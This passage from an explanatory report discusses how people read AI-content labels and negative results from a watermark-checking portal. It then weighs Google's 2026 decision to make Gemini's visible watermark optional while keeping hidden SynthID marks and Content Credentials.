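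Negative results are another reason not to apply the label experiments' findings directly to the portal. Participants who saw an unlabelled post were told nothing about its origin, whereas portal users who get a negative result have asked about the file and are told explicitly that the software did not detect a watermark. That answer might reassure them more than a missing label would. But users are also paying attention when they see the portal's warnings, which could make them more cautious. Only a study of the portal itself can show which effect is stronger.

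### Gemini's visible mark becomes optional

In August 2026, Google began letting Gemini users turn off the visible logo on what they create, which made viewers more dependent on checks. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* reports that the option covers images, videos and music, except in countries such as China where the law requires a visible mark. The files keep their hidden SynthID watermark and Content Credentials.

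Turning off one setting removes the logo from all new images until the user turns it back on. Pixel Magazine's *Google tira o logótipo do Gemini mas o rasto fica nos pixels* (2026) reports that some users found the setting already off. If so, their images may have lost the logo without their choosing to remove it.

Google gave little explanation for the change. Josh Woodward, the vice-president in charge of Gemini, called it a "papercut fixed", meaning a small annoyance removed. In July, The News International's *Gemini may soon drop Nano Banana's visible watermark* (2026) had described the logo as one of users' most persistent complaints and noted that rival image generators were dropping visible watermarks.

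There is a reasonable case for the change. Pixel Magazine calls the logo security theatre because anyone could erase it in seconds with ordinary editing software. It did little to stop people who wanted to deceive, and it spoiled pictures for everyone else. Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) presents not having to crop out the logo as the main benefit for users. This may also help SynthID, because a file that nobody has cropped or retouched should keep a stronger hidden signal.

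The argument against letting creators turn off the logo concerns people who don't mean to deceive anyone. They have no reason to erase a logo, so viewers get a hint that AI was involved even if they suspect nothing, including when strangers repost a joke picture as news. Without the logo, viewers find out only if they run a check or a social network adds a label, which networks do inconsistently.

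How much viewers lose without the logo is uncertain, because none of the three label studies tested a small company logo. A logo probably has less effect than the words "AI-Generated", since viewers have to notice it and know what it stands for. The loss still probably outweighs the gain for realistic pictures of public figures and news events, where a false belief can spread quickly. Google could keep the logo compulsory for those pictures and leave it optional for birthday cards and product mock-ups, although its software would sometimes misclassify a picture.
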